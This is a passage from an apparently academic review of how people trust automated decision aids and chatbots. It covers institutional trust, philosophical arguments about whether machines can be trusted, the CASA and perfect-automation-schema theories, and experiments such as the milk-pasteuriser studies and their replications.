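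Guardians also have drawbacks. Insurance can make the insured careless, and rules that stop agents from abusing their discretion also stop them from using it well. For example, a maker that has to pay for a new certificate after every software change may leave a known flaw unfixed. A certificate can also mean less than people assume. The standard of competence that Shapiro describes requires agents to follow the basic procedures of their trade, so they can meet it and still make many honest errors. An aid could pass every required step and still be poor at finding explosives.

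Shapiro admits that her account is broad, and she leaves open why agents take so few of their many opportunities to cheat. Applying her theory to operators raises a further difficulty. The screener depends on the certifier even if she has never heard of it. Shapiro can count this dependence as trust because she deliberately defines trust without reference to the principal's state of mind. But Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and a screener can hardly have an attitude to an organisation she doesn't know exists. The sociological accounts explain persuasively what makes trust in an aid reasonable, but they provide much less evidence about what operators have in mind.

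### Safeguards and appearances

McKnight and Chervany's concept of institution-based trust comes closer to describing what the operator thinks, because it consists of beliefs that researchers can ask about in a questionnaire. These beliefs are structural assurance (that safeguards are in place) and situational normality (that things look as they should). Situational normality closely resembles Luhmann's basis for system trust.

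A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Suppose the screener has seen the aid's certificate and knows that the regulator inspects it every year, but on her first morning she finds it running on an old laptop propped on a chair. Her structural assurance may be high, but the situation does not look normal. At another airport, the checkpoint is spotless and the staff wear smart uniforms, but nobody has ever certified the aid. A screener there might feel comfortable until she asked about the safeguards.

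In principle, operators can check safeguards more easily than a general sense of order, because they can ask to see a certificate. But certificates can mislead. Shapiro describes stock swindlers who told investors that "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." would insure their money. The company had no assets, often belonged to the swindlers or their associates, and used a logo much like that of the federal agency that insures American bank deposits. Shapiro notes that this trick often convinced even cautious investors.

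The concept of structural assurance also doesn't specify whom the safeguards protect. An airport might promise never to discipline a screener for opening a flagged bag. This gives her a good reason to follow the aid's alerts, but no reason to think they are right. If researchers asked whether she felt protected by the rules at work, she could say yes and still distrust the aid, so her answer would help explain why she relies on the aid but reveal little about whether she trusts it.

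### The employer, the maker, the regulator and the machine

An aid usually has several institutions behind it, and the screener may trust some of them more than others. She may also trust the technical system itself.

| Object of trust | What the screener expects | News that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (the airport) | It chose a suitable aid and maintains it | The airport let the maintenance contract lapse |
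| Maker | It designed the aid carefully and reported its tests honestly | The maker left failed trials out of its sales material |
| Certifier or regulator | It tested the aid properly and would withdraw approval if necessary | The certifier passes every product it is paid to test |
| Technical system | It finds weapons | The aid keeps outlining hairdryers |

Some of this news affects more than one row. A maker that hides failed trials probably sells worse aids, so the screener also has reason to trust the machine less. How much less depends on what else she knows, since months of good alerts would be evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's honesty. The hairdryers are harder to interpret because the fault could lie in the design or in the airport's settings, or the certifier could have used test bags with no hairdryers in them.

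The people we blame when something goes wrong can show whom we had been trusting. The philosopher Philip Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, applies this idea to several accidents and scandals. After a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, people lost trust in the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in engineers generally. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the more recent collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, people also came to distrust the companies and the government bodies that oversaw them. Nickel concludes that trust in engineering has become more diffuse as states, large companies and auditors have taken on more responsibility for technological risk.

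The Volkswagen case also shows that people can trust a product without trusting the institutions behind it. The company had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions during the test. An owner could reasonably still trust the car to start each morning after she had stopped trusting the company and begun to wonder whether she could trust the regulator.

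Whom people blame after an accident is imperfect evidence of whom they trusted beforehand, though, because they tend to blame whoever the newspapers name or the courts can fine, and they may never have thought about that company before. Nickel also suggests that diffuse trust may leave people yearning for something more personal, and that they find this in "smart" products or famous technology entrepreneurs. If so, some of the warmth people feel toward a talking aid could be a reaction to how impersonal the organisations behind it are.

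### Measuring trust in an employer

Employers are the easiest institutions for researchers to study because their employees are all in one place. Vanhala, Puumalainen and Blomqvist (2011), in *Impersonal trust*, developed a questionnaire to measure employees' trust in their employer and tested it on 166 people from various Finnish organisations. They define impersonal trust as an employee's expectations about the employer's capability and fairness. Employees rate 18 statements about capability and 13 about fairness on a five-point scale from total disagreement to total agreement.

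The capability statements cover the organisation's long-term prospects, top management, technology and competitiveness, and how well it runs its activities. The fairness statements cover pay, promotion, training, internal communication and whether people act fairly. One concerns whether the employer has kept its promises about the employee's career.

Vanhala (2020), in *Trust as an organizational knowledge sharing enabler*, tested the scale again to see whether impersonal trust differs from trust in one's supervisor. The respondents were 411 blue-collar workers at a forestry company and 304 white-collar workers at an information technology company, both in Finland. A statistical model that treated the two kinds of trust as separate factors fitted the answers much better than one that combined them. The usual measure of misfit (lower is better) was 0.044 for separate factors and 0.122 for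 a single factor at the forestry company, and 0.051 and 0.123 at the technology company. Employees can therefore trust their supervisor but not the firm, or the reverse.

Employees with more impersonal trust also tended to be more committed to their employer (standardised coefficients of 0.89 at the forestry company and about 0.7 at the technology company) and more satisfied with their jobs (0.57 and 0.60). Vanhala writes that trust influences both, but each employee answered only one questionnaire, so commitment and satisfaction could also influence trust. Some of the fairness items performed poorly, especially those about fair play, and the two groups responded differently to the competitiveness items.

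The scale has a larger problem when applied to decision aids. The questionnaire archive EMERGE lists all 31 statements, and three are about technology. They cover whether the employee's own tools work properly, whether the organisation's crucial equipment is reliable, and whether help comes when there is a technical problem. A screener who thinks well of the aid could agree with the first two for that reason alone, and so score higher on trust in her employer.

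Including the three technology statements makes sense for Vanhala's purposes, since providing working equipment is part of being a capable employer. But if a researcher used the full scale to test whether trust in an airport leads to trust in its screening aid, the two would be related partly because the questionnaire about the airport already asks about technology. The researcher could leave out those three statements, or ask separately about the airport's choice of equipment and the equipment itself. Studies of pilots and of brand names examine more directly how trust changes when the institution differs.

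### More impersonal trust, and new people to trust

If Luhmann and Zucker are right about the long-term shift toward impersonal trust, digital technology may be continuing it. Lumineau, Schilke and Wang (2023) argue in *Organizational Trust in the Age of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that trust within and between organisations will become more impersonal, as trust in digital systems increasingly replaces trust between people who deal with each other. They expect characteristic-based and institution-based trust to become more important.

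At the checkpoint, a screener who was unsure about a suitcase used to ask the colleague beside her, whose judgement she knew. Now she looks at the outline. According to Lumineau and colleagues, she still has to trust people, but they are third parties in charge of the system and its data. One might be an engineer in another country who sets the alert threshold. The screener has lost some of the controls that Shapiro describes, such as being able to watch her colleague at work and hearing about it if he was careless.

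Lumineau and colleagues' essay argues about where trust is heading but does not measure it. Its prediction also leaves open what people will notice. A screener may need to trust the distant engineer because her work depends on him, yet experience all of her trust as trust in the aid. Conversational systems could widen this gap between whom people depend on and what they feel they trust, because a chatbot someone talks to every day feels like a partner, while the people who trained it stay out of view.

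### Can only people be trusted?

The philosophical argument is meant to hold whatever operators notice. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, where they quote the slogan that "people trust people, not technology". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trusting is more than relying. It involves expecting the other party to act from good will, or to respond to a commitment.
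2. A machine has no good will and cannot respond to a commitment, because it lacks the necessary mental states and motives.
3. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, and anyone who speaks of trusting a machine is mistaken, speaking loosely or really trusting someone else.

How people react to being let down supports the first premise. Someone whose shelf gives way is annoyed, but she feels betrayed if it falls because a friend who promised to hold it wandered off, even though the damage is the same. Philosophers who accept the argument think that trust is the attitude that makes betrayal possible, and that a shelf cannot betray anyone.

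Whether trust requires good will or commitment affects whether institutions can be trusted. An airport can make commitments by signing contracts and issuing policies, but it is less clear that it can have good will toward anyone. If trust requires good will, the argument that rules out trust in machines may also rule out trust in regulators and companies, leaving only trust in the individuals who work there. The commitment version fits the institutional view better. It also fits Lewis and Weigert's observation that people feel indignation, beyond disapproval of a broken law, when doctors perform unnecessary operations for money or judges take bribes.

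Nickel distinguishes trust from reliance in terms of commitment. In what he calls strategic reliance, a person relies on something for purely practical reasons, without thinking that it should take her reliance into account or that it is committed to any standard. A driver may rely on a bridge in this way. Nickel then considers whether "trust in automation" is anything more than strategic reliance, and one answer he examines is that engineers "stand behind" their products. On this view, users would trust the engineers through the technology, much as a theatre audience credits or blames a director who never appears on stage.

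Nickel finds two problems with this answer. First, it makes the engineers the object of trust and leaves out the automation, although the user relies on the automation for the particular task. No engineer has looked at the grey suitcase, and if the aid learned from examples, no engineer wrote the rule that picked it out either. Second, engineers are also responsible for banisters and buses, so the answer gives no reason to think that automation is a special case.

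A defender could accept the second point. Perhaps someone who leans on a banister does trust the builder, in which case automation needs no special treatment. The first problem is more serious, because the screener wants to know whether the aid is right about this suitcase, and the engineers' good intentions don't settle that. Two equally honest and careful makers could still produce aids of very different accuracy.

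Nickel concludes that trust in automation can be more than strategic reliance. He bases this partly on the engineers' role and partly on the human-like features that invite trust, but thinks neither is enough alone. He adds that advanced automation represents the world and draws inferences, so people can judge it by standards that don't apply to a bridge. His example is Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, whose answers people can assess for relevance and even sincerity. Nickel allows that this trust may be thinner than trust between people, but doubts that it is thinner than trust in institutions. He wrote before today's chatbots, which give people far more to judge in this way than Watson did.

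Nickel also proposes two conditions for warranted trust in automation. The first is that the user would accept the reasons behind the system's output as relevant to her own interests if she knew them and thought them over. He imagines a recruiter who wants a diverse workforce and uses software that ignores applicants' sex and age. If she thinks diversity requires taking sex into account, the software fails this condition. The second is that the user has some support for expecting the system to do its job adequately. This support can be her own experience, the judgement of well-informed colleagues, or a commitment by the designers and the organisation using the system to take her interests into account.

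The second condition gives institutions a different role from the one they have in the philosophical argument, because an institution can be a reason to trust an aid without being the thing trusted. A screener on her first morning could trust the aid itself because of the maker's commitment. This seems to fit the screener better than the claim that her trust in the aid is really trust in the maker, and it still explains why a scandal at the maker should worry her.

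Everett and colleagues argue that even if the philosophers are right about what trust requires, it is a separate question whether people treat AI as something they can trust. They describe a preprint in which participants found "I trust the AI" a natural and sensible sentence, but not the equivalent sentences about the moon or the number five. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people regard AI as capable of good intentions, and they connect it with the theory that people treat computers as social actors.

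The finding counts against the claim that talk of trusting AI sounds like nonsense to ordinary speakers. It is weaker evidence that they credit AI with good intentions, because the moon and the number five are unusual comparisons. Neither does a job for anyone, so there is little to trust them to do. Many people would say "I trust my brakes" without supposing that the brakes mean well, and Nguyen's climber trusts her rope. Comparing AI with brakes, a calculator and a named company would show more about what people mean when they say they trust an AI. If "I trust the AI" sounded no different from "I trust my brakes", the phrase would not be evidence of person-like trust. Asking the same people whom they would blame for a wrong answer could help show whether they had the company in mind.

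## Two views on whether people trust AI as they trust a person

Someone who says "I trust the AI" may trust it much as she trusts her brakes, or in a way closer to how she trusts her doctor. Psychologists have two main theories about this. One is that people apply to machines the social rules they use with one another, so they trust a machine much as they would trust a person. The other is that people have expectations of machines that they don't have of people, so trust in machines develops and breaks down differently. Both theories assume that people can trust the machine itself, and not only the institutions behind it.

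### Computers as social actors

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people's interactions with computers are "fundamentally social". According to their theory, called "computers are social actors" or CASA, people respond socially to computers even though they know they are using a machine. Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding Human-AI Trust in Education*, list three features that encourage this response: the machine produces words, its responses depend on several earlier inputs, and it fills a role that people used to fill. A chatbot has all three, while a baggage-screening aid that only draws red outlines has at most the last.

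Some of the best-known evidence is about politeness. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) asked people to evaluate a computer. People rated it higher when the request for the evaluation came from that computer than when it came from a different one, much as they soften criticism when they give it to someone's face. Other experiments found that people respond to flattery from computers and apply gender stereotypes to them. Li and colleagues describe one in which people preferred medical robots that seemed female and security robots that seemed male.

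Some of these effects may not have lasted. Leichtmann and Nitsch tested a version of Nass and colleagues' politeness effect with robots in 2020, and their data did not support it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, argues that the theory is out of date for the machines it originally described. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect but people aged 43 to 51 still do. Perhaps people who grew up with talking devices have learned to treat them as devices. If so, new kinds of machine might bring the effect back until people get used to them.

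Even a reliable politeness effect would be only indirect evidence about trust, since people can be polite to a salesman they don't trust. It would also make trust harder to measure, because users might rate a chatbot's answers higher when the chatbot asks for the rating than they would on a separate questionnaire.

### Performance trust and moral trust

If people trust machines as they trust a person, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust between people suggests that they would look for three qualities. *Ability* means having the skills needed in a particular area. *Benevolence* means wanting to do good to the person who trusts. *Integrity* means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

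A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease might judge its ability, integrity and benevolence differently. She might think it knows housing law but doubt its integrity because it seems to agree with whatever she hopes is true. She might also doubt its benevolence if it keeps recommending a paid legal service. In the model, all three judgements affect how willing she is to make herself vulnerable by signing the lease on the chatbot's advice.

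Everett and colleagues review a newer model that divides trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust is about whether the system is capable and reliable. Moral trust is about whether it is ethical and sincere. Being ethical means following moral norms and trying to do good, which roughly covers benevolence and integrity, while being sincere means being genuine and authentic. Sincerity may have mattered less for early algorithms, but Everett and colleagues think it matters more now that language models have a reputation for "lying". The model applies even if the AI has no morals, as long as users judge it as if it did.

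The balance between the two kinds of trust seems to vary with the system. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. They also cite a preprint on 20 AI systems, in which performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, but a weaker one for autonomous killer drones.

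The drones also show that moral trust is not always interpersonal-style trust. Someone who calls a killer drone immoral may be condemning the army that uses it, or automated killing in general, without thinking the drone has a bad character. Judgements of sincerity are better evidence that people treat a machine like a person, because it makes little sense to call a red outline insincere.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

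The main alternative to the social theory is the unique agent hypothesis, which holds that people respond to machines in ways specific to machines. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) proposes that both can be right, depending on how human-like the machine seems.

Madhavan and Wiegmann had already compared the two kinds of trust in a theoretical review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). They accept that people apply some interpersonal norms to intelligent machines, but argue that people start out expecting a human adviser to make mistakes and adapt, and a machine to perform consistently and almost without error. If a colleague overlooks a knife, the screener may think that he was tired and will be more careful next time, but if the aid overlooks one, she may conclude that it can't detect that kind of knife and will miss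 it again.

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* says that people commonly expect near-perfect performance from machines whose behaviour they haven't yet seen, an assumption called the perfect automation schema. It gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted made-up references. But the example doesn't show that these users expected perfection, because they may have had no reason to doubt the references, as Levine argues about similar cases.

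In its review of earlier work, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes two parts of the schema. *High expectations* are beliefs that automation performs very well, and *all-or-none beliefs* are beliefs that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

A calculation shows why the two parts can have such different effects. Suppose two operators both expect an aid to be right about 97 per cent of the time. One has a graded belief, which the Beta distribution represents as having seen 28 right answers and one wrong one. The other thinks in all-or-none terms, giving a 95 per cent chance that the aid is sound and right 99 times in 100, and a 5 per cent chance that it is broken and right only half the time.

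The aid then makes one error. For the all-or-none operator, the probability that the aid is sound and makes an error is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability that it is broken and makes an error is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. After the error, she puts the chance that the aid is sound at only 28 per cent (0.0095/0.0345).

| Expected accuracy | Graded belief | All-or-none belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 0.97 | 0.97 |
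| After one error | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| After five more right answers | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Both operators start with the same high expectation, but the all-or-none operator loses far more trust. She also regains it quickly, because a broken aid would be unlikely to get five answers in a row right. All-or-none beliefs can therefore explain a steep fall in trust but not, on their own, a slow recovery. Her trust might recover slowly if, for example, she stopped using the aid and never saw the five right answers.

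The schema may also help explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests. An operator who expects perfection may trust the aid too much until its first error, then overreact to the errors she sees and trust it less than its record warrants.

### Facebook and Microsoft Access

Researchers in information systems asked which beliefs about a technology best predict how people respond to it. Some used questionnaires about ability, benevolence and integrity, while others asked about the system-like qualities of *functionality* (having the features needed for the task), *helpfulness* (providing adequate and responsive help) and *reliability* (working properly every time). Unlike benevolence, helpfulness does not imply good intentions, so even a help menu can have it.

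Both kinds of questionnaire predicted people's responses, but nobody had explained when to use which. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, proposed that the choice depends on the technology's perceived humanness, or how much people see it as like a person rather than a tool. They compared Facebook, which they expected people to see as more human-like, with the database program Microsoft Access. Human-like trust had stronger effects than system-like trust on users' responses to Facebook, and the reverse was true for Access. In a second study, the two technologies also differed in social presence (the feeling of being with someone) and in the opportunities they offered for social interaction.

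This proposal came out of earlier work. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight found that Facebook users distinguished all six beliefs from one another. *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, 2011) included a recommendation agent as a technology of medium humanness, between Facebook and Access. Later studies that Pitts and Motamedi describe fit the same pattern: human-like trust mattered more for the home-rental platform Airbnb, and system-like trust mattered more for mobile banking.

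However, Facebook and Airbnb may seem human-like because they connect people, which would be weak evidence of whether people would trust a machine as they trust a person. Someone who calls Facebook benevolent, for example, may be thinking of her friends there or the company that runs it rather than the software. A chatbot is a better test because its user is not talking to another person.

### Human-like and functional trust in chatbots

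Pitts and Motamedi applied Lankton and colleagues' distinction to chatbots in a survey of 229 undergraduates at an American university in autumn 2024. They expected human-like trust to have the stronger effect on all four outcomes they measured, but it had the stronger effect on only one. The table gives standardised path coefficients, which estimate how strongly each kind of trust is related to an outcome when the other kind is held constant.

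| Outcome | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Willingness to depend on the chatbot | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Intention to use it | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Pitts and Motamedi conclude that students have a distinct kind of trust in chatbots, which fits neither the model of trust in people nor the model of trust in technology. But their measures of human-like and technology-like trust were hard to separate, with a correlation of 0.82. This is partly because the survey counts ability as a human-like quality, although tools can have it too. One of the ability statements describes the chatbot as a "capable and proficient tool". The result for willingness to depend on a chatbot may therefore reflect beliefs about its competence as much as beliefs about its character.

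The students' ratings of individual statements were also mixed. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.00 to the statement that chatbots have the functionality to assist them, but only 2.83 to the statement that a chatbot would be sincere. They gave an average of 2.58 to the statement that a chatbot would not fail to assist them, which is lower than one would expect from people who think machines are nearly perfect. Most of them had used chatbots before, though, and may have expected more before that.

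In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a chatbot more human-like makes people trust it more, which a survey can't show. Their experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's presentation (such as its name, informality and response speed) and its sociability (such as its warmth and follow-up questions). On a five-point scale, people rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least human-like one. They did not find it more competent or intelligent, and it didn't increase trust everywhere. Features that increased trust in some countries could reduce it in others.

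In an earlier study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and almost a quarter mentioned whether it understood their point of view. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth, morality or consciousness. Yet when asked directly in a questionnaire, 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious. People may agree that a chatbot has a human quality when asked, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves, so it is risky to infer interpersonal-style trust from their agreement with statements about benevolence or sincerity.

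Emotional support seems the most likely use of a chatbot to involve interpersonal-style trust, because people tell it things they might otherwise tell a friend. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for this purpose. Empathy and human-likeness formed a single factor in their answers, which the paper calls humanlikeness. Humanlikeness predicted trust, but only weakly (a standardised coefficient of 0.15). Personalisation was a stronger predictor (0.26), and privacy was by far the strongest (0.49).

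Privacy can matter in both kinds of relationship. People want a friend to keep their secrets, but with a chatbot they may worry about what the company does with their data. The study therefore suggests that trust can be partly impersonal even in intimate conversations. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, though, so people who already trusted a chatbot may have been more inclined to believe it was private.

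The link between humanlikeness and trust also varied between groups. It was strongest in Britain and the United States and not significant in Italy and Spain. It was absent among users aged 45 and over. This group overlaps with the one that still showed social responses in the preprint on generational differences, but both results can be right if people respond socially to a machine without trusting it more. Older users did see more practical benefit in a chatbot that seemed human-like.

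Other users seem to regard chatbots mainly as tools. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and interviewed some teenagers. The students used chatbots mostly to find information and improve their writing, and the researchers did not see the strong emotional trust that some media reports describe. But the study was largely about schoolwork, so it provides little evidence about teenagers who use chatbots for company.

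Some research supports a position between the two theories. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022), people's trust in a social robot fell between their trust in an AI and their trust in a human. Webb's thesis, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, used videos of artificial agents and found that viewers may base trust more on an agent's performance than on its human-like traits. Viewers thought the agents had similar minds to one another, whatever they looked like, but different minds from humans. People might therefore see such machines as having some kind of mind without applying the standards they use for people.

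### Where the predictions differ

The two theories make different predictions about how trust begins, what happens after an error, and what restores it.

| | If people apply social rules to machines | If people have separate expectations of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Depends on social cues, as with a stranger in the same job | High, because people expect near-perfect performance |
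| Fall after an error | Similar to the fall after a person's error, but larger if the error looks dishonest | Larger than after a person's error, especially among people with all-or-none beliefs |
| Recovery | Easier if the machine seems well-meaning | Depends on evidence that the machine now works |
| Apology or human-like voice | Can increase trust without adding information | Makes little difference unless it says something about performance |

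High initial trust would not by itself confirm the perfect automation schema, because it could also come from operators' trust in the manufacturer. Low initial trust would be more of a problem for the schema, and Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found that people generally trusted human support more than technical systems.

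The fall in trust after an error is harder to interpret, because treating a machine like a person could make the fall smaller or larger. People may forgive a human-like machine as they would forgive a colleague's slip, and de Visser and colleagues found that trust in more human-like agents was more resilient. But INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school publication, argues that people feel more betrayed when an AI they see as having agency fails them or acts against their interests. Both could be true if people forgive honest mistakes but not apparent bad faith. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the apparent reason for an error and how human-like the machine seems.

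Measuring how trust recovers tests the theories best when operators keep seeing the machine's answers, because without new evidence their trust may stay low whichever theory is right.

Apologies have a similar problem because they often contain information. If an aid announces, "I'm sorry, I missed the knife because the bag was too full", the screener learns when to check its work more carefully. Her trust might recover for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare the apology with a plain message with the same explanation. If the apology restored more trust, the social theory would have better support.

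A human-like voice or manner also tests the theory only if it makes the machine seem more human. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that simple human-like features neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it. That result is weak evidence against the social theory, because the features gave participants no added reason to apply social rules to the agent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment is a stronger challenge, because their chatbot did seem more human but did not gain trust everywhere.

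## Whether operators trust an aid before they have evidence

Few experiments ask operators about an aid before they use it, though this is the direct way to look for default trust. Researchers usually take the first rating after a practice session or a first trial, when the operator has already seen the aid at work, so they learn more about how trust changes than about where it starts. An experiment with this later first rating, which tested a theory about couples, produced the best-known finding about early trust in machines.

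### From couples to a milk pasteuriser

In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust between partners develops in stages, beginning with *predictability*. A woman notices, for example, that her new boyfriend phones when he says he will. After enough of these calls she credits him with *dependability*, a judgement about his character rather than any one call. *Faith* comes last. It lets her "go beyond the available evidence" and feel sure of him in situations they have never faced, such as a serious illness.

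Muir applied the model to machines in 1994. She expected operators to notice first that a machine behaves consistently, then to rely on it as a whole, and only later to assume that it will cope with conditions they have never seen it handle. If she is right, operators have little default trust, because trust that goes beyond the evidence develops last.

For *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) built a simulated milk pasteurising plant to test the model. Operators had to heat as much milk as they could to the right temperature. They could set the pump that fed the heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. After each session they rated the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it, and their overall trust in it. Of the first three ratings, faith was the best predictor of overall trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir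 had expected the reverse order.

Early in training, the operators who most expected the pump to perform well in future were also the ones who trusted it most overall. This does not show that people trust a new machine before they have evidence about it, because the same pattern could appear in a group whose trust was low. The operators had also finished a training session before they gave their first ratings, so they had already used the pump.

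Other results from the experiment suggest that operators paid close attention to evidence. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to separate equipment in the same plant. Otherwise, trust changed very little with experience.

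### Two failed replications

The same five researchers have twice tried and failed to reproduce the faith-first order. Lee, Yamani and colleagues reprogrammed the pasteuriser and followed the original procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021). Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), describes the experiment in detail.

Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan trained for at least eight sessions, until they scored above 80 per cent in four runs in a row. They then ran nine versions of the plant. In some versions the pump pumped exactly the amount set, while in others it pumped 10 per cent too much or varied at random. The display could be wrong in the same ways. Three students let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating explained on its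 own (R², where 1 is all of it).

| When the students gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After running the plant with no errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability ranked first every time, perhaps partly because of the wording. For dependability, the students rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and for overall trust, they rated how far they trusted it. Most people would take these as nearly the same question. But Muir and Moray had asked the same questions in English, so the wording doesn't explain why their result was different. The difference may be due to chance, because nine people is a very small sample for ranking three closely related ratings,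 and Muir and Moray's sample was even smaller.

Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, then ran two more experiments with the pasteuriser, the second with engineering students like those in the original study. In both, dependability was the best early predictor, and predictability and faith became important later. This order differs from both the one Muir predicted and the one she and Moray found. In another study in Lee's thesis, also with engineering students, faith became the best predictor only once the students felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked. Because faith came with understanding, this result is closer to Muir's original idea than to a leap of faith.

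Lee suggests that people have changed since the original study about thirty years earlier, when automation was much less familiar. Her students spent 64 per cent of their time in automatic mode, compared with 12 per cent in the original study. Eight of the twelve students chose the automatic pump from the start of training to the end. In interviews, students said that controlling the pump by hand was difficult and that they expected the automatic mode to get better scores.

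That expectation may have come mostly from doubt about their own skill, though it looks like default trust. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe and colleagues, 2018) points out that people will use even unreliable automation when they can't manage a task by hand. A student who thinks the pump is mediocre but expects to do worse by hand has good reason to leave it on automatic.

After the failed replications, there is little reason to believe that trust in machines typically starts with faith, which was a popular argument for default trust. But the replications do not show that operators start without trust, because the researchers took no ratings before the students first used the automatic pump, and the order of the predictors does not indicate the level of trust.

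### Asking before the first trial

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides better evidence about how much people trust an aid at first. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. Before they had seen it make any mistakes, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable.

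The students lost this favourable opinion once they had seen the aid make mistakes, and they then distrusted it even when it was reliable. This pattern fits the perfect automation schema, though the students may also have started with high trust because researchers had supplied the aid.

Students who were told why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more. A baggage screener who hears that an aid often confuses laptop batteries with explosives, for example, knows which alerts to doubt. She also learns to expect occasional mistakes, so the next one surprises her less, but this doesn't help her tell good advice from bad. In the soldier studies, explanations increased trust even when the aid didn't deserve it, so they seem to have worked at least partly by making errors easier to excuse.

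The students faced nothing like a soldier's risk, and the aid was a simple detector from more than twenty years ago. But the studies show that people can think well of an aid they have not used, and that seeing it make a few errors can reverse that opinion.

### What one right or wrong answer does to trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how individual errors affected trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory 40 times. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they remembered, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and could then change their choice. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

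| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Other things being equal, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. At these rates, an aid has to be right roughly three times out of four to keep trust steady. The Beta model gives the same ratio for someone who expects an aid to be right 75 per cent of the time.

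Other differences in the table are harder to justify. When participants had chosen the right picture and the aid disagreed, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so the evidence about its accuracy was the same. Participants apparently judged the aid partly by how its mistake affected them. A baggage screener may likewise lose more trust in an aid after a false alarm that makes a passenger miss a flight than after one that doesn't.

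These figures describe learned trust, because Yang and colleagues took the first trust rating after participants had completed a practice session and the first test. They also told everyone in advance that the aid was imperfect, which may have prevented the sharp disappointment that Dzindolet and colleagues saw.

Kraus and colleagues' experiments on automated driving also suggest that warning people about possible malfunctions affects their trust. In the first, 31 people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. Their trust rose steadily during the first part of the drive. It dipped when the car asked them to take over, and in one group it dipped again when the system malfunctioned, but it recovered each time as the car kept driving without problems. In the second experiment, trust did not dip after a malfunction among people who had learned beforehand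 why malfunctions might occur and what the car would do about them.

The car drove itself, so it was not strictly a decision aid, and its failures in the simulator hurt nobody. Still, the quick recovery of trust in the car contrasts with the distrust of the soldier detector. One likely reason is that, after the failure, passengers kept seeing evidence that the car drove well. People who can ignore an aid's advice may pay less attention to whether it has improved.

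### An aid that gets better

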